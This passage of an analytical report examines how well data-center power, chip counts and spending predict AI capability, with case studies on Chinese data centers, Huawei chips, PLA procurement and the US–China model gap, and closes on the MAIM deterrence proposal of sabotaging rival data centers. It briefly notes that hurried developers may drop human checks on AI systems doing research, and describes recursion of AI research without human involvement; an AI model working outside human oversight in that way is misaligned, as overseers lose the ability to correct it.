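In November 2026 the database covered about 45 percent of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30 to 78 percent, and most of the sites were American. Failing to find a large data center in another country is therefore weak evidence that none exists. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a think-tank paper on export controls, suggests that China could hide large groups of chips at aluminum smelters or in industrial parks, where heavy power use is normal. This is speculation, but a method that depends on recognizing data centers could miss chips hidden this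 way.

### Announced, built, powered and used

By January 2026, Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) had identified more than 350 announced campuses that would each need over 100 MW. If all were built, the campuses would need at least 35 GW in total. The 99 sites that Epoch AI covers had a combined capacity of about 20 GW in late 2026, including cooling. The two lists cover different sites, so the gap between them does not measure how many projects failed, but adding up announcements would clearly overstate the capacity that exists.

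Epoch AI includes a planned data center only after construction has started and completion looks likely. Even then, schedules slip and sites shrink or grow. Microsoft paused construction of Fairwater's second phase in January 2025. Reading that pause as a cancellation would probably have been a mistake, because in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Epoch AI still expects Fairwater to become the largest site it tracks, with 2,263 MW in 2028.

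A finished building may also have to wait for electricity. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) follows the construction of a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, that belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI business of the rocket company SpaceX:

| Date | What the images showed | Estimated IT power in operation |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Land clearing beside an existing building | None |
| September 2025 | Chillers for about 200 MW, but gas turbines not fully connected | None listed |
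| October 2025 | Turbines apparently connected | 239 MW |
| January 2026 | A new set of cooling fans almost complete, two more under way | 239 MW |
| April 2026 | The first new set in operation | 490 MW |
| June 2026 | Cooling for about 850 MW and generators for about 900 MW | 946 MW |

In September 2025, an observer who counted only the chillers would have estimated the site at 200 MW, although its power supply was not ready. There was a smaller mismatch in January, when new cooling equipment was going up but the estimate of working compute had not changed.

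According to Epoch AI, the data centers it covers also typically use less than their working capacity, drawing 60 to 80 percent of it on average because of idle time and maintenance. A data center's owner may not be its only user, either. By August 2026, Anthropic and Cursor, a maker of coding software, were using Colossus 2 alongside SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that SpaceX had changed its business model to rent some of its data center capacity to outside customers. An analyst who credited all of Colossus 2's compute to SpaceXAI's own models would have overestimated those models and missed some of the compute available to Anthropic.

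### From megawatts to FLOP

Colossus 2 is a good worked example because SpaceX disclosed the site's chip numbers in its S-1, the document an American company files before first selling shares to the public. The filing lists 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, 110,000 of the newer GB300s, and an expansion of at least 220,000 GB300s, for a total of at least 440,000. Epoch AI counts the expansion as complete because the cooling and generators visible in June could support nearly all of it. Dividing 946 MW by 440,000 gives about 2.15 kilowatts per chip.

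A lower figure of 1.9 kilowatts per chip would give about 500,000 chips, roughly 60,000 too many. SpaceX gave about 210 MW for the first 110,000 chips, or 1.9 kilowatts each, but this seems to include only the servers, so the analysts add 14 percent for the other computing equipment in the building.

Each chip can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, meaning that it stores each number in 16 binary digits. Real training runs do not reach this peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. If the run achieves 40 percent of the peak and lasts 90 days, the calculation goes like this:

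- Chips: 946 MW ÷ 2.15 kW ≈ 440,000
- Peak speed: 440,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ = 1.1 × 10²¹ operations a second
- Speed at 40 percent: 4.4 × 10²⁰ operations a second
- Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds: 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP

At 8-bit precision, which Epoch AI believes most of the largest training runs now use, the chips are twice as fast and the total could be up to 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Utilization of 30 percent would lower the total by a quarter. The biggest unknown is how much of the site one training run gets, which a satellite image can't show. If a run gets a tenth of the chips, the original estimate falls to 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

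The site has grown since June. By late November 2026, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW, enough for about 580,000 chips of the same kind. The same run on the whole site would use about 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Cleanview, which also studies the site's power supply from satellite images, estimates roughly 550,000 chips. The close agreement makes both estimates more credible, although both groups may be relying on some of the same company statements.

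When owners don't disclose how many chips a data center holds, analysts have to guess which chips are inside from the owner's known purchases. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* shows the estimate for a Huawei data center in Wuhu, China, falling from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000 in less than a week in early November 2026. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The estimate fell because the analysts had revised their view of the chips inside, while the power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW. On the new figures, a megawatt at Colossus 2 supports more than four times as much computing as a megawatt at Wuhu.

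### How well compute predicts capability

There is good evidence that more training compute makes better models. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports a simple formula that links training compute directly to accuracy on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models. A developer can use such a formula to decide how large a model to train, since it knows its own data and methods. Outsiders have a harder job because they must compare models from developers who use different data and methods, many of them secret.

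In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) related the scores of 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, to each model's training compute, release period and developer. The models were released between late 2022 and early 2025. Compute explained 32 percent of the variation in scores across all the models and 45 percent among those from major developers. Much of the variation in both groups remained unexplained even after the researchers accounted for developer and release period.

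They estimate that ten times as much compute would raise a typical model's score from 50 percent to about 69 percent. But models from the same developer also differ greatly in how efficiently they use compute. Among the ten main developers, the gap between a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency and one at the 10th was equivalent to a factor of 41 in compute, so two models with equal compute could score about 65 and 35 percent. An analyst who knew a model's exact training compute would still be unsure of its effective compute by a factor of about six in either direction. The uncertainty about a site's power is only a factor of 1.4, so better satellite images would do little to improve an estimate of capability.

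The link looks stronger among the best models. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to training compute. This figure comes largely from breaking down the scores of two models, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 30 and 85 percent. They measured the improvement in log-odds, a scale that allows for the difficulty of gaining points near the top. The total gain was 2.5. Extra compute contributed 2.9 and better methods about 1.0, but GPT-4.5 made unusually poor use of its compute, which took away 1.3. (The figures do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

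The calculation uses an unofficial estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is more than all of Colossus 2 could have done in 90 days in June 2026 at 16-bit precision. Yet GPT-4.5 came out in early 2025. According to Epoch AI, the largest known site in late 2024 had the equivalent of only 100,000 H100s. At 40 percent utilization, that site would have needed about three years to do that much computation, or about a year and a half at 8-bit precision. Unless OpenAI combined several very large sites, the estimate is probably much too high.

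If GPT-4.5 used a tenth as much compute as estimated, the formula would attribute about 2.1 of the 2.5 points to compute, and the model would look less wasteful. But when Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the unofficial estimates, they still found that compute was the main source of progress at the frontier.

More seriously, they left out reasoning models, which do extra computing before answering and which developers have relied on heavily since late 2024. With ten of them added to the analysis, progress at the frontier depended less on training compute, although compute was still the largest factor. The strongest statistical evidence that compute matters therefore comes from a kind of model that is no longer the best available.

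*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses compute to estimate how good a model could be, rather than how good it will be. On four of the six benchmarks it covers, the best accuracy attainable with a given amount of compute stayed fairly stable over time. Models with similar compute still differed widely, because many fell short of that limit. This suggests that compute is better evidence of how good a model could be than of how good a particular model is.

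### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the division of compute

A developer has to divide its compute among training, experiments and customers. In 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on inference, according to figures that Epoch AI compiled from press reports, so research and development took about 60 percent. But most research compute goes to work other than the final training run, which produces the released model. Before that run, developers test ideas at smaller scales, generate training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026) reported this in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, using new evidence from MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had recently gone public. If final runs also take less than half of Anthropic's research compute, they account for less than 30 percent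 of its total compute spending.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* finds, based on press reports, that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. OpenAI then changed how it used its training compute, so the size of a training run was no longer a reliable guide to how good the model was.

Earlier versions of GPT, OpenAI's main series of models, had each used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue this trend. GPT-5 used far less. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that its final training run was probably even smaller than that of GPT-4.5, which came out a few months earlier.

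Developers train a model in two stages. In pre-training the model learns from a very large amount of text, and in post-training developers improve it for particular kinds of work. Until 2024 most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New post-training methods then let a model reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In the article's example, a model cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, the same performance would take $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.

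OpenAI could have used the new methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, data and time. Competition was fierce, and Anthropic's models had been better at coding. So OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model. GPT-5 still did better than GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, yet its new model used a smaller training run than its predecessor and was no worse. An outsider who saw the spending increase could reasonably have expected a larger run and, after learning that the run was smaller, a worse model.

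OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, so the comparison is an estimate. The comparison also depends on what counts as training compute. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, some of the larger model's compute arguably counts toward the smaller model's total as well.

GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, even though the largest training runs were growing about fivefold each year. Epoch AI expected this to be temporary, because developers could not keep expanding post-training so fast without running out of compute. A change of method can raise or lower the share of compute that goes to training, so outsiders cannot assume that the share will stay constant.

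### What each sign supports

| Sign | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | A ceiling on the compute in use worldwide | Where the chips are and who uses them |
| An announced campus | A company's intention to build | Whether it will build, and how much |
| A building under construction | A rough date for new compute | Which chips it will hold, and for whom |
| Working cooling and power equipment | A ceiling on the compute at the site | How much of it goes into one model |

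A country's total number of chips is a particularly poor guide to how good its best model is. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI was using 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. CSIS projected that the United States would have about three times as many AI chips as China by then, but argued that what matters is whether China can bring enough chips together for one developer to match the Americans. It thought China could already do so for training runs on about 100,000 chips.

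The ceiling on training compute also depends on how long the run lasts and whether the developer uses other sites. A developer could double the 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the example by training on Colossus 2 for 180 days instead of 90, or by linking it to a second data center of the same size. The figure is therefore a limit for one site in 90 days, not a limit on what a rich developer can train.

Analysts can estimate when a data center will be ready because construction takes time and is hard to hide from satellites. Forecasts of Soviet missile launchers in the 1960s were accurate for launchers already under construction and poor for later ones, and data center forecasts have a similar limit. Construction times also vary. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives about two years for building Stargate Abilene. Colossus 2 in Memphis had its first chips running about eight months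 after land clearing began, partly because it started with an existing building. An analyst who applied the Abilene schedule to Colossus 2 would have predicted its start more than a year too late. These estimates also cover only the hardware. The developer would still have to train a model on it, and might not use the site for training at all.

Chip purchases and new data centers don't show what the compute is for. A company that expects many more customers needs much the same chips, cooling and power as a company that plans a record training run. A new data center is about equally likely in either case, so it should hardly change an analyst's view of which the company is planning. Soviet SS-6 rockets posed the same problem, because a factory could be making them to launch satellites or to supply missile sites.

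Better methods also raise the limit on AI capability without any new construction. Mertens and colleagues estimate that methods shared across the field made training compute 7.5 times as effective between the earliest and latest periods they studied. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score on the benchmark they used fell by a factor of 50. These findings seem to conflict with the stable limits reported in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. The difference may arise partly because typical models were catching up with what the best ones could already do.

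Future gains are even less certain. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), if progress continues at the upper end of current estimates, developers could match a given capability with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. The 440,000 chips in Memphis could then produce a model that would take 4.4 million to 44 million of the same chips with today's methods, and satellite images would show no change at the site.

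## Has AI capability already been misjudged from chips and buildings?

Observers have already misjudged AI capability from hardware and spending, in both directions. Chinese military writers overestimated American AI, partly because they relied on inaccurate projections of American investment. Estimates of national compute suggest a much longer American lead over China than tests of the two countries' models have found. Some other well-known episodes that resemble false alarms don't qualify, either because nobody seems to have drawn the wrong conclusion or because it is too early to tell.

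### Data centers without customers

In 2023 and 2024, Chinese local governments, state-backed firms and property speculators launched more than 500 AI data center projects. Over 150 were operating by early 2025, but EMARKETER's *From boom to bust*, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that up to 80 percent of the new computing capacity stood unused. The data centers that Epoch AI tracks typically draw 60 to 80 percent of their working capacity. If the figure for unused capacity is right, anyone who assumed the new Chinese sites were equally busy would have overestimated the work their chips were doing by a factor of three or four.

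The builders had planned to rent out their chips to companies training AI models. Then the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that anyone could download. AIwire (2025) reports that smaller companies gave up on training large models just as hundreds of data centers were about to open. Demand was shifting to inference, which often needs fast responses and therefore sites near big cities. Many of the new centers were in remote areas with cheap power. According to TechSpot, local officials had backed the centers to advance their own careers and revive the economy, often with little regard for demand. *China's AI data center boom goes bust* (Tom's Hardware) reports that many centers were out of date before they were fully running.

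The investors clearly misjudged the market. If someone had counted the buildings and credited China with matching capability, that would also be a false alarm about AI, but none of these accounts describes such an estimate.

Idle chips still have value, because their owner can sell them, move them or find a new customer. Yet Chinese developers complained of a shortage. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* covers a later summit at Tsinghua University, where Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's work on language models, said the scale of computing was Chinese labs' biggest disadvantage. Chips can sit idle during a shortage because a developer that needs tens of thousands in one place has little use for chips scattered over hundreds of small sites, many of them badly built.

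### Plans for 115,000 chips in the desert

In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Chinese companies wanted to install more than 115,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips in 39 planned data centers in Xinjiang and Qinghai, in western China. US rules barred the sale of these chips to China. The reporters relied on investment approvals, tenders and company filings.

The plans were quite specific. 3DTested's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that about 80,500 of the chips were planned for a single county, Yiwu. If they had all arrived, Yiwu would have come close to the largest known AI site of late 2024, which had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. One company, Nyocor, planned to install 625 servers with eight chips each, starting with 250. Bloomberg confirmed that a data center was under construction near Yiwu.

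But naming a chip in a plan doesn't show that anyone has bought it. The Decoder reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a US Commerce Department official, considered chip smuggling into China an established fact. *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*, from RCR Wireless, reports that US officials nevertheless doubted the operators could get that many. Nvidia said that smuggled chips were no basis for a large data center. Lennart Heim, who studies compute and AI policy, wrote in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that even the highest estimates of smuggling were typically in the tens of thousands of chips. The western data centers alone would have needed more than that.

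Some of the coverage reported the plan as fact. Bloomberg's article, as quoted on the link blog skybrian, described what the largest compound could do "if they can pull it off", but the headline of Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* said that China already had the chips. The article itself said only that operators were scheduled to install them. Politicians made the same change to the missile forecasts when they left out the word "could".

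Local governments approved these projects in the last quarter of 2024, at the end of the building boom that left many other centers empty. Officials and companies had good reasons to file ambitious plans whether or not they could get the chips, so the approvals are weak evidence that the chips would arrive. The construction site is better evidence, but it shows only that a building was going up. Bloomberg itself correctly concluded that the companies had a plan, so its report was not a false alarm. The documents did not support the headline about secured chips.

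### DeepSeek's fifty thousand chips

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and people immediately wanted to know how many chips the company had. One answer was 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, made up of 30,000 H20s, 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. 3DTested repeats this figure and adds that DeepSeek trained R1 on all of them.

That statement combines two claims, one about what DeepSeek had and one about what it used for a single model. Even if the first is right, the second is doubtful, because a final training run usually takes only a minority of a developer's compute. More than half of the supposed stock were H20s, which Heim describes as optimized for deployment. They may still have helped train R1, since reasoning models learn partly by producing many trial answers, but nobody can work out the size of R1's training run from a list of the company's chips.

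The total is also poor evidence of smuggling. According to Heim, Nvidia made the H800 by slightly modifying an older chip to exploit errors in the 2022 export rules, and H20s were still reaching China when R1 came out. Only the 10,000 H100s, a fifth of the total, would suggest that DeepSeek had evaded the rules.

Most Americans had made the opposite mistake about DeepSeek. According to American Affairs, its release surprised the United States even though the company had published earlier models, perhaps partly because specialists had spent the previous years correcting exaggerated claims about Chinese AI. For example, some observers thought the Chinese system WuDao 2.0 was ahead because it had more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. But WuDao's count was inflated because it combined the predictions of a series of models, and having more parameters does not necessarily make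 a model better.

In 2023 Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argued that fears of being overtaken by China were overblown. According to CSET's summary of her article, *The Illusion of China’s AI Prowess*, she wrote that Chinese language models lagged behind American ones and relied heavily on American research. Jeffrey Ding, who studies Chinese technology, made a similar point in Asterisk's *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*. He had found that Chinese labs took one and a half to two years to match GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020.

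Toner and Ding were right about the models of the time. But a reader who assumed that lag was permanent would have been unprepared for R1, just as American officials embarrassed by the missile gap later forecast too few Soviet missiles.

### Counting Huawei's chips

Huawei designs China's best AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend. An estimate of its chip supply based only on Chinese factories would have missed a large source in Taiwan. According to Heim, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 3 million dies, pieces of silicon that each become a chip or part of one, for Huawei, which had ordered them through another Chinese company to get around export controls. Heim estimates that these dies gave China as much computing power as about a million H100s, far more than anyone thought it had obtained by smuggling.

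The case also shows why die counts need converting into H100 equivalents. On Heim's figures, each die is worth about a third of an H100, so treating 3 million dies as 3 million H100s would overstate the total about threefold. Counting only what Chinese factories could make would have left out all the dies from Taiwan.

Forecasts of Huawei's current output have the same difficulty. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, reports that Huawei is expected to make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026. He says their combined computing capacity is less than 1 percent of what its American competitors will produce, and concludes that Huawei is not catching up with Nvidia.

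In 2025 Heim estimated that 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips could do the work of 100,000 Nvidia B200s. If the newest Huawei chips are about as good as the 910C, 750,000 of them equal about 250,000 B200s. For that to be less than 1 percent of American output, American companies would have to make the equivalent of more than 25 million B200s in a year. The percentage therefore depends heavily on the conversion rate and on which American chips it includes. Huawei could be far behind even if its output is more than 1 percent of the American total.

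Bresnick's 750,000 is a forecast for a year that is not over, so nobody can check it yet. Both high and low figures are also likely to have advocates. People who want tighter export controls can cite a low figure as evidence that the controls are working, while companies that want permission to sell chips in China can cite a high one as evidence that China will soon manage without American chips.

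### What the Chinese military asked for

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, publishes many of its requests to suppliers. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, draws on thousands of these requests from the past three years, including hundreds for advanced American-designed AI hardware. In May 2025, for example, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s for research on electromagnetic and infrared modeling using models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Another unit wanted a DeepSeek model to help command groups of unmanned vehicles. In July 2024, a unit sought 10 million core hours on a supercomputer and required a supplier that could provide older Nvidia chips.

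These requests are good evidence against the claim by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that the Chinese military "simply can't rely" on American chips because of security concerns. Even one genuine request shows that at least one unit was willing to use them, and there are hundreds.

The requests are much weaker evidence of how strong the PLA's AI is. A request comes before a purchase, and the supplier may never deliver. Even if the laboratory got its 16 H100s, they would fill only two servers. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that they cannot assess the scale of the PLA's use of American chips from the documents, or make comprehensive claims about its adoption of AI. But they also write that the PLA "is deploying those models for military use cases". The requests show that units want to deploy the models, but not that working systems have reached the field.

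In his later article, Bresnick notes that many requests involve fairly small sums and short deadlines. He infers that the PLA is trying out many technologies quickly and cheaply to see which work. That is a reasonable reading, and it suggests experiments more than a large force of finished systems. He also points out that some military systems, especially those that recognize images, do not need advanced chips. A lack of H100s would therefore not prove that the PLA lacked those systems.

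The documents could also make the PLA look weaker than it is, because a military is unlikely to advertise its most sensitive projects. McFaul and Bresnick say their sources reveal little about the PLA's offensive cyber work. Testimony published by CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, describes China's military uses of AI as still secret and notes that AI is harder to analyze because it is mostly intangible.

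Some analysts look instead at what Chinese specialists write for each other. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* examines 59 journal articles from 2020 to 2022 in which Chinese defense experts discuss obstacles to military AI. These articles can correct impressions formed from official plans alone. But they are biased too, because an engineer who wants a bigger budget has an incentive to emphasize what is missing.

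### A large gap in chips, a small gap in tests

Estimates of national compute all give the United States a large lead. A chart in Heim's commentary shows the United States with 77 percent of compute and China with 12. An article in *Foreign Affairs* gives American companies about 70 percent and Chinese ones about 10, and Asialink's *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution* puts the split at about 75 and 15 percent.

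How far behind should Chinese models be if compute decided everything? Suppose that a country's largest training run is always in proportion to its total compute, and that the largest runs in both countries keep growing about fivefold each year. The lag is then:

lag in years = log(American compute ÷ Chinese compute) ÷ log(5)

| Estimate | American share | Chinese share | Ratio | Lag the ratio implies |
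|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 77% | 12% | 6.4 | 14 months |
| Foreign Affairs | About 70% | About 10% | 7 | 15 months |
| Asialink | About 75% | 15% | 5 | 12 months |

Heim also writes that the United States has roughly ten times as much compute as China, which is more than his chart supports. A ratio of ten would imply a 17-month lag.

Estimates based on the models themselves show a much smaller gap between the United States and China. In *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (May 2025), the security company Recorded Future judged that Chinese models were probably three to six months behind. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap in 2026 at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14, and notes that it shrank while the United States was tightening its controls on chips. Kyle Chan testified to a House committee in April 2026 that China's best models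 still lagged by "several months or more".

Two other figures for 2026 are narrower in scope. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to use, were about four months behind the frontier. Many leading open-weight models are Chinese, but this figure doesn't strictly compare countries. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

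By the formula above, a lag of four to seven months corresponds to a compute ratio of only about 1.7 to 2.6. Anyone who inferred the quality of Chinese models from China's share of the world's chips would have expected them to be much worse than they were. That error is a missed warning. Asia Society says one influential school of American strategy assumes that denying China compute would preserve a lead in models, and the short lag undermines that assumption.

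Heim explains that the inference fails because training the best models takes only a fraction of a developer's compute, so a country with far fewer chips can still give one important project what it needs. Chinese developers also have advantages that a national chip count leaves out. Bresnick reports that ByteDance and Alibaba train models on advanced American chips in other countries. McFaul and Bresnick mention reports that Chinese labs have used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation may let a lab that is behind use less compute than the leader did.

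### Where the compute gap still matters

Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025. On most of these estimates, he was too optimistic about China by a matter of months, whereas a forecast based on the compute ratio would have been wrong by most of a year. Gradient Flow's *China's AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* disagrees that he was too optimistic and says that the overall lead has changed hands more than once since early 2025. The ranking depends on which tests one uses and when.

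He still thought compute mattered. A country with less of it can support fewer leading developers, train fewer models at once and serve fewer users. He compared AI systems to remote employees and argued that a country with ten times the compute could put roughly ten times as many of them to work, in fields from drug discovery to logistics. He also warned that export controls could have a greater effect later, once training runs needed hundreds of thousands of chips in one cluster.

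Developments since then partly support him. Carnegie Endowment's *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2026) finds that American companies have regained some of their advantage over the past year, citing the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. It attributes part of the change to the American companies' much greater capital and compute. Gradient Flow considers Chinese open-weight models competitive but finds a large American lead in coding agents, which carry out long programming tasks on their own. It also says chip shortages are slowing Chinese labs. Researchers at the Tsinghua summit estimated a less than 20 percent chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years.

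Chan compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft alone spent in 2025. Spending, like every other input, is an unreliable measure of capability, but these figures make it plausible that the gap in compute will last.

The claim about ten times as many AI workers also infers capability from chips. It assumes that both countries keep their chips equally busy, that their models need the same amount of computing for each task, and that customers have useful work for all the AI workers. The idle data centers of 2025 show that owning chips does not create demand. If Chinese models needed half as much computing for each task, a tenfold lead in compute would give only a fivefold lead in work done. Heim's argument is sound about the limits on each country, but estimates of the number of AI workers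 should rely on evidence of actual use.

### Chinese fears of American AI

Chinese specialists made the clearest overestimate in this period. To study their views of military AI, CSET examined 58 journal articles that PLA officers, defense engineers and academics wrote between 2016 and 2020. The writers tended to overestimate American military AI compared with what public sources reported. Some had relied on outdated or inaccurate projections of American investment and of how American forces would use AI weapons. The study compares their discussions to the missile gap.

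This case meets the test for a false alarm better than any of the Chinese data center cases. Identifiable people inferred a military capability partly from projected spending and deployment, and what others could observe did not support their conclusions. However, public reporting could have missed secret American programs. The articles were also about weapons, not the chips used to train language models. Even so, the writers often cited the supposed gap as a reason for China to invest more, much as American senators had cited the Soviet bombers.

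Jack Shanahan (2023), a retired American general who led two Pentagon organizations that brought AI into the armed forces, has worried about the same error on both sides. In his *Written Testimony* to a Senate forum on AI, he warned that exaggerated claims about AI, together with uncertainty about other countries' military progress, were "fueling a dangerous cycle of mutual suspicion and misinterpretation". He said leaders in both China and the United States were convinced that the other side was rapidly developing military AI, and he feared that each would rush untested systems into service.

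Shanahan's remedy addresses the problem behind the bomber gap and the missile gap, though he mentioned neither in this testimony. He asked the intelligence agencies for regular comparisons of the United States with China and Russia, covering everything from technology and funding to how each military was reorganizing to use AI. He rejected the idea that the United States had "lost" an AI race and thought that the PLA had much the same trouble as the Pentagon in moving from trials to wide use. In the same testimony, he also asked for substantially more money for military AI and said that the United States must not slow down.

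### How well the Cold War comparison fits

Chips are dual-use, since the same processor can help model a weapon or answer a customer's question about a refund. Analysts who fear a military program can therefore find signs of one in almost any large purchase of chips, as the CIA found signs of a nuclear program in Iraq's purchase of aluminum tubes.

People who sell weapons or software also gain from alarm, as they did in the past. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that strict rules on technologies such as facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Defense companies later used the same fear to argue for more military AI, and the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. That does not make the warnings false. The Air Force had a stake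 in bombers during the bomber gap, and the Soviet Union did have some Bisons.

Commercial demand makes large purchases of AI chips common, so a purchase alone is weak evidence that the buyer has a military program. Missile sites were easier to interpret because no Soviet company bought intercontinental missiles to serve its customers. Once analysts had confirmed a launch site, they knew roughly what it was for.

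Boasts are easier to check when a developer releases its model. Khrushchev could announce mass production of missiles without letting anyone see one, but outsiders can download an open-weight model and test it. This is the main reason the error about Chinese models did not last as long as the missile gap. The check is imperfect because a developer may keep a better model to itself, and tests can overstate a model's ability. For example, in some trials of WuDao 2.0, the way researchers posed the questions made the model look stronger than it was.

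A second bomber plant makes more of the same bomber, but more compute can produce a better model as well as more copies of it. Owners can also switch chips from serving customers to training models far faster than the Soviet Union could turn factory output into missiles on launch pads. Spare compute therefore deserves more attention than spare factory space did, even when nobody is using it for anything dangerous.

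AI makes missed warnings more likely in one respect, because a military can download a large model without ever having trained one, whereas the Soviet Union could not deploy missiles that nobody had built. The PLA laboratory that asked for 16 H100s wanted to run models that DeepSeek and Alibaba had already trained, and satellite images would not have revealed its two servers. The Cold War comparison fits such military systems best, because governments keep them secret and outsiders cannot test them. Analysts have to rely on purchase requests, speeches and journal articles, which is not much more evidence than their predecessors had in 1955.

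## What would a false alarm about AI cost, and what would catch it?

A government that believes a rival is pulling ahead in AI might speed up its own development, tighten export controls, sabotage a data center, or accuse a treaty partner of cheating. If it had wrongly inferred the rival's lead from chips and buildings, the damage would depend on which of these it chose.

| Decision | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed warning | Can the government undo it? |
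|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up its own development | Wasted money, hurried safety work, and a rival with a reason to hurry too | It falls behind and has less time to catch up | Partly, since it can cut spending but can't slow the rival down again |
| Tighten export controls | Lost sales, and a stronger reason for the rival to make its own chips | The rival gets chips that nobody can take back | Mostly, though some customers won't return |
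| Accuse a treaty partner | The treaty may collapse, and later accusations carry less weight | The partner goes on cheating | Only with an apology |
| Sabotage a data center | Harm to ordinary users, retaliation, perhaps war | The rival finishes a dangerous system | No |

The more harm a false alarm would do, the stronger the evidence should be before anyone acts on it. Evidence that justifies a stricter look at export licenses may fall far short of justifying an attack. No treaty limits how much AI the United States or China may develop, so the treaty case is hypothetical for now. But the false accusation over the *Yinhe* shows that even without a treaty, a mistake can make later warnings harder to believe.

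Speeding up has risks, though it looks like the safest of the four because it attacks nobody. A developer that thinks it is behind may drop human checks on AI systems that do research, since the checks slow the work to human speed. It will also buy more chips and put up more buildings. The rival's analysts will see this and may raise a false alarm of their own, with real purchases and construction as evidence.

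### Sabotage as deterrence

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that a country that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every field, might develop weapons that defeat its rivals' nuclear forces. It argues that rivals would therefore sabotage any attempt to build it, and that fear of sabotage would discourage everyone from trying. The paper calls this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

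The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power holds back because the other would retaliate. Under MAIM, a state strikes before its rival has attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. A state would begin with mild disruption and escalate if the rival carried on. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, writes that a state could use cyberattacks on data centers, or even physical strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure that advanced training needs.

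The clearest trigger is an intelligence recursion, the term Hendrycks and his co-authors use for AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement, each generation building the next. American and Chinese developers may be only months apart today, but Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion could give whoever starts first a lead that rivals couldn't close.

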